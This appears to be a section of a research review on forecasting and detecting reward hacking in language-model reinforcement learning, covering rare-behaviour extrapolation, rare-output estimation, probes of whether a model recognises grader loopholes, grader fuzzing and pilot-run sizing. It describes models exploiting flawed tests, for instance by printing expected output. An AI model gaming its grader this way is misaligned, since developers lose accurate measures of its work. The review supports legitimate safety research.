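A large training set may contain a few prompts on which an exploit is far more likely than on any prompt in a small test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such extremes. For each test prompt, they measured the probability p of a given behaviour and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line:

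log(share of prompts scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maximums, predicts a line like this for the top end of many distributions. The researchers extended the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set.

Suppose the behaviour has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ on the top 1% of prompts and at least 10⁻⁵ on the top 0.1%. The size of the exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and a straight line means that it falls by a sixth of its current value each time the fraction of prompts becomes ten times smaller. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1 in 15,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 3,000.

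The main tests of this method used requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Fitting a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and those forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

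The method assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of prompts as the smaller one and that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the distribution's tail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and mostly measured the probability of one fixed text, which is quicker than sampling but misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer, and successfully predicted the worst cases among reworded requests. Their extrapolation was easier, because they used 30% of the requests to predict the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large.

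Both studies forecast a fixed model's behaviour, so in reinforcement learning such a forecast would hold only for the start of the run. It could still show whether a larger set of problems is likely to include some on which the policy already exploits the grader often enough to earn its first rewards.

### Estimating without finding an example

Direct sampling and importance sampling both give an estimate of zero unless the sample includes an exploit. Wu and Hilton looked for alternatives in a much simpler setting in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random text to small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely output. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method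 was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

One approach uses gradients to search for inputs that produce the token, then applies importance sampling. Another, activation extrapolation, needs no examples of such inputs. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the token.

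Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton give a case where searching for an input would fail because it is practically impossible to find one that a secure hash function turns into a particular output. The probability of that output is still easy to calculate by treating the function as random. An exploit could likewise be hard to find even if its probability can be estimated from the model's internals.

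Later work makes the ranking less clear. Many of the importance sampling estimates were exactly zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted all the methods' estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without that adjustment. The searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. The paper's own method reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps, so a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each. Its estimates were less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

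The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a run is safe might reasonably prefer a method that errs in that direction. However, an exploit is usually a whole program or answer, not a single token, and nobody has yet used these methods to forecast one in a training run.

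### Testing what the model can tell about its grader

A model may be able to recognise an exploit before starting to use it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call this ability PRIME in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had much the same three loopholes as those in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments.

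At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the proper ones. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

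On average, the PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained exploitation (a rate of at least 25%) began near step 164. The score also helped predict later exploitation beyond what the current exploit rate could. Checkpoints with an exploit rate under 5% but a high PRIME score had an average exploit rate of 37% 20 steps later, while those with a rate of 15–30% but a low score reached 25%.

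This warning comes during a run, so it can't forecast beforehand whether an exploit will be found. The 40-step lead depends on the 0.35 threshold, which the researchers chose to describe these runs, so it needs testing on new runs. The questions used examples of known exploits, so a low score wouldn't rule out other kinds of exploit.

A high score doesn't guarantee exploitation either. When the researchers switched a model to the proper tests, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3% over 80 steps, but its PRIME score stayed above 0.7. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They link the quick return to the persistent score. But an exploit rate of 3% is already high compared with those in the judge experiments, so sampling the model would also have given a warning.

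### Fuzzing the grader

Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to the programs that grade answers in reinforcement learning. The method alters answers in ways likely to cause trouble, such as giving two contradictory results or printing the expected output instead of returning it. It then compares a flawed grader's decisions with those of a stricter one.

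The flawed graders accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray planted the flaws, so these figures show that fuzzing can detect such flaws, but not how common they are. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source grader, accepted 10 of 60 answers that the study counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether this is a loophole depends on the format the developer requires.

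A pre-run test that finds no exploit needs to be interpreted as carefully as a training run that finds none. The open-source program jsonschema rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the test didn't show whether it would reject a properly formatted call with the wrong content.

Ray also ran a search that used only the grader's rewards. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials, and within four queries in all 100. But the search chose from a fixed pool of answer templates that included many exploits. If about three quarters of the templates had worked, random picks would have done just as well. A language model's own answers could contain far fewer exploits, and Ray states that the experiments don't estimate exploit rates in neural network training.

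Fuzzing measures what a grader accepts, so an exposure audit also needs samples from the starting policy. Fuzzing can help developers remove loopholes before training. In the mathematics grader, requiring a marked final answer cut the false acceptance rate from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero on the same cases.

### Small pilot runs

A pilot run tests the whole process, including how rewards change the policy, but it can easily be too small to find what a full run would. The timing formula from the judge experiments gives a rough idea of the difference. It puts onset at about step 280 divided by the exposure, so an exploit should take hold within a run if

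propensity × chance of reward × total samples ≥ 280

| Run | Total samples | Lowest propensity × chance of reward expected to take hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of 256 samples | 25,600 | 1.1% |
| 300 steps of 256 samples | 76,800 | 0.36% |
| 1,000 steps of 8,192 samples | 8.2 million | 0.0034% |

By this estimate, the largest run could find exploits about 320 times rarer than the smallest could, though the exact limits will differ between training setups. In the actual 300-step runs, no pattern below about 0.75% was the first to take hold, but three patterns between about 0.35% and 0.57% later replaced the first exploit. The formula still shows why a developer who sees no exploit in a pilot can't predict the same for a run with hundreds of times as many samples, unless they have also measured the propensity.

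A pilot run on a smaller model can underestimate or overestimate the risk. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes with the same loopholes and training budget. The final exploit rate was 8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% for the 7-billion one and 65% for the 14-billion one, so a pilot with the smallest would have badly underestimated the risk. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, reinforcement learning alone led the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the exploit but not the 7-billion one. A weaker model may be less able to carry out an exploit, but it also succeeds honestly less often, so training has fewer honest solutions to reinforce instead.

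A pilot should therefore use problems as hard for the pilot model as the real ones will be for the full model. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, patterns on easy problems did not become common even at exposures of up to 9.4 rewarded samples per step, nearly five times the exposure that was enough on hard ones. Exposure adjusted for how often the judge accepted the policy's other answers separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure alone.

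Developers can also check whether a pilot run can produce an exploit at all. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against a judge built to accept any answer without a boxed result. Exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. It is therefore unlikely that their runs with real judges stayed free of exploitation because the training setup couldn't learn exploits. A 100-step pilot would have failed this check because it would have ended before exploitation began.
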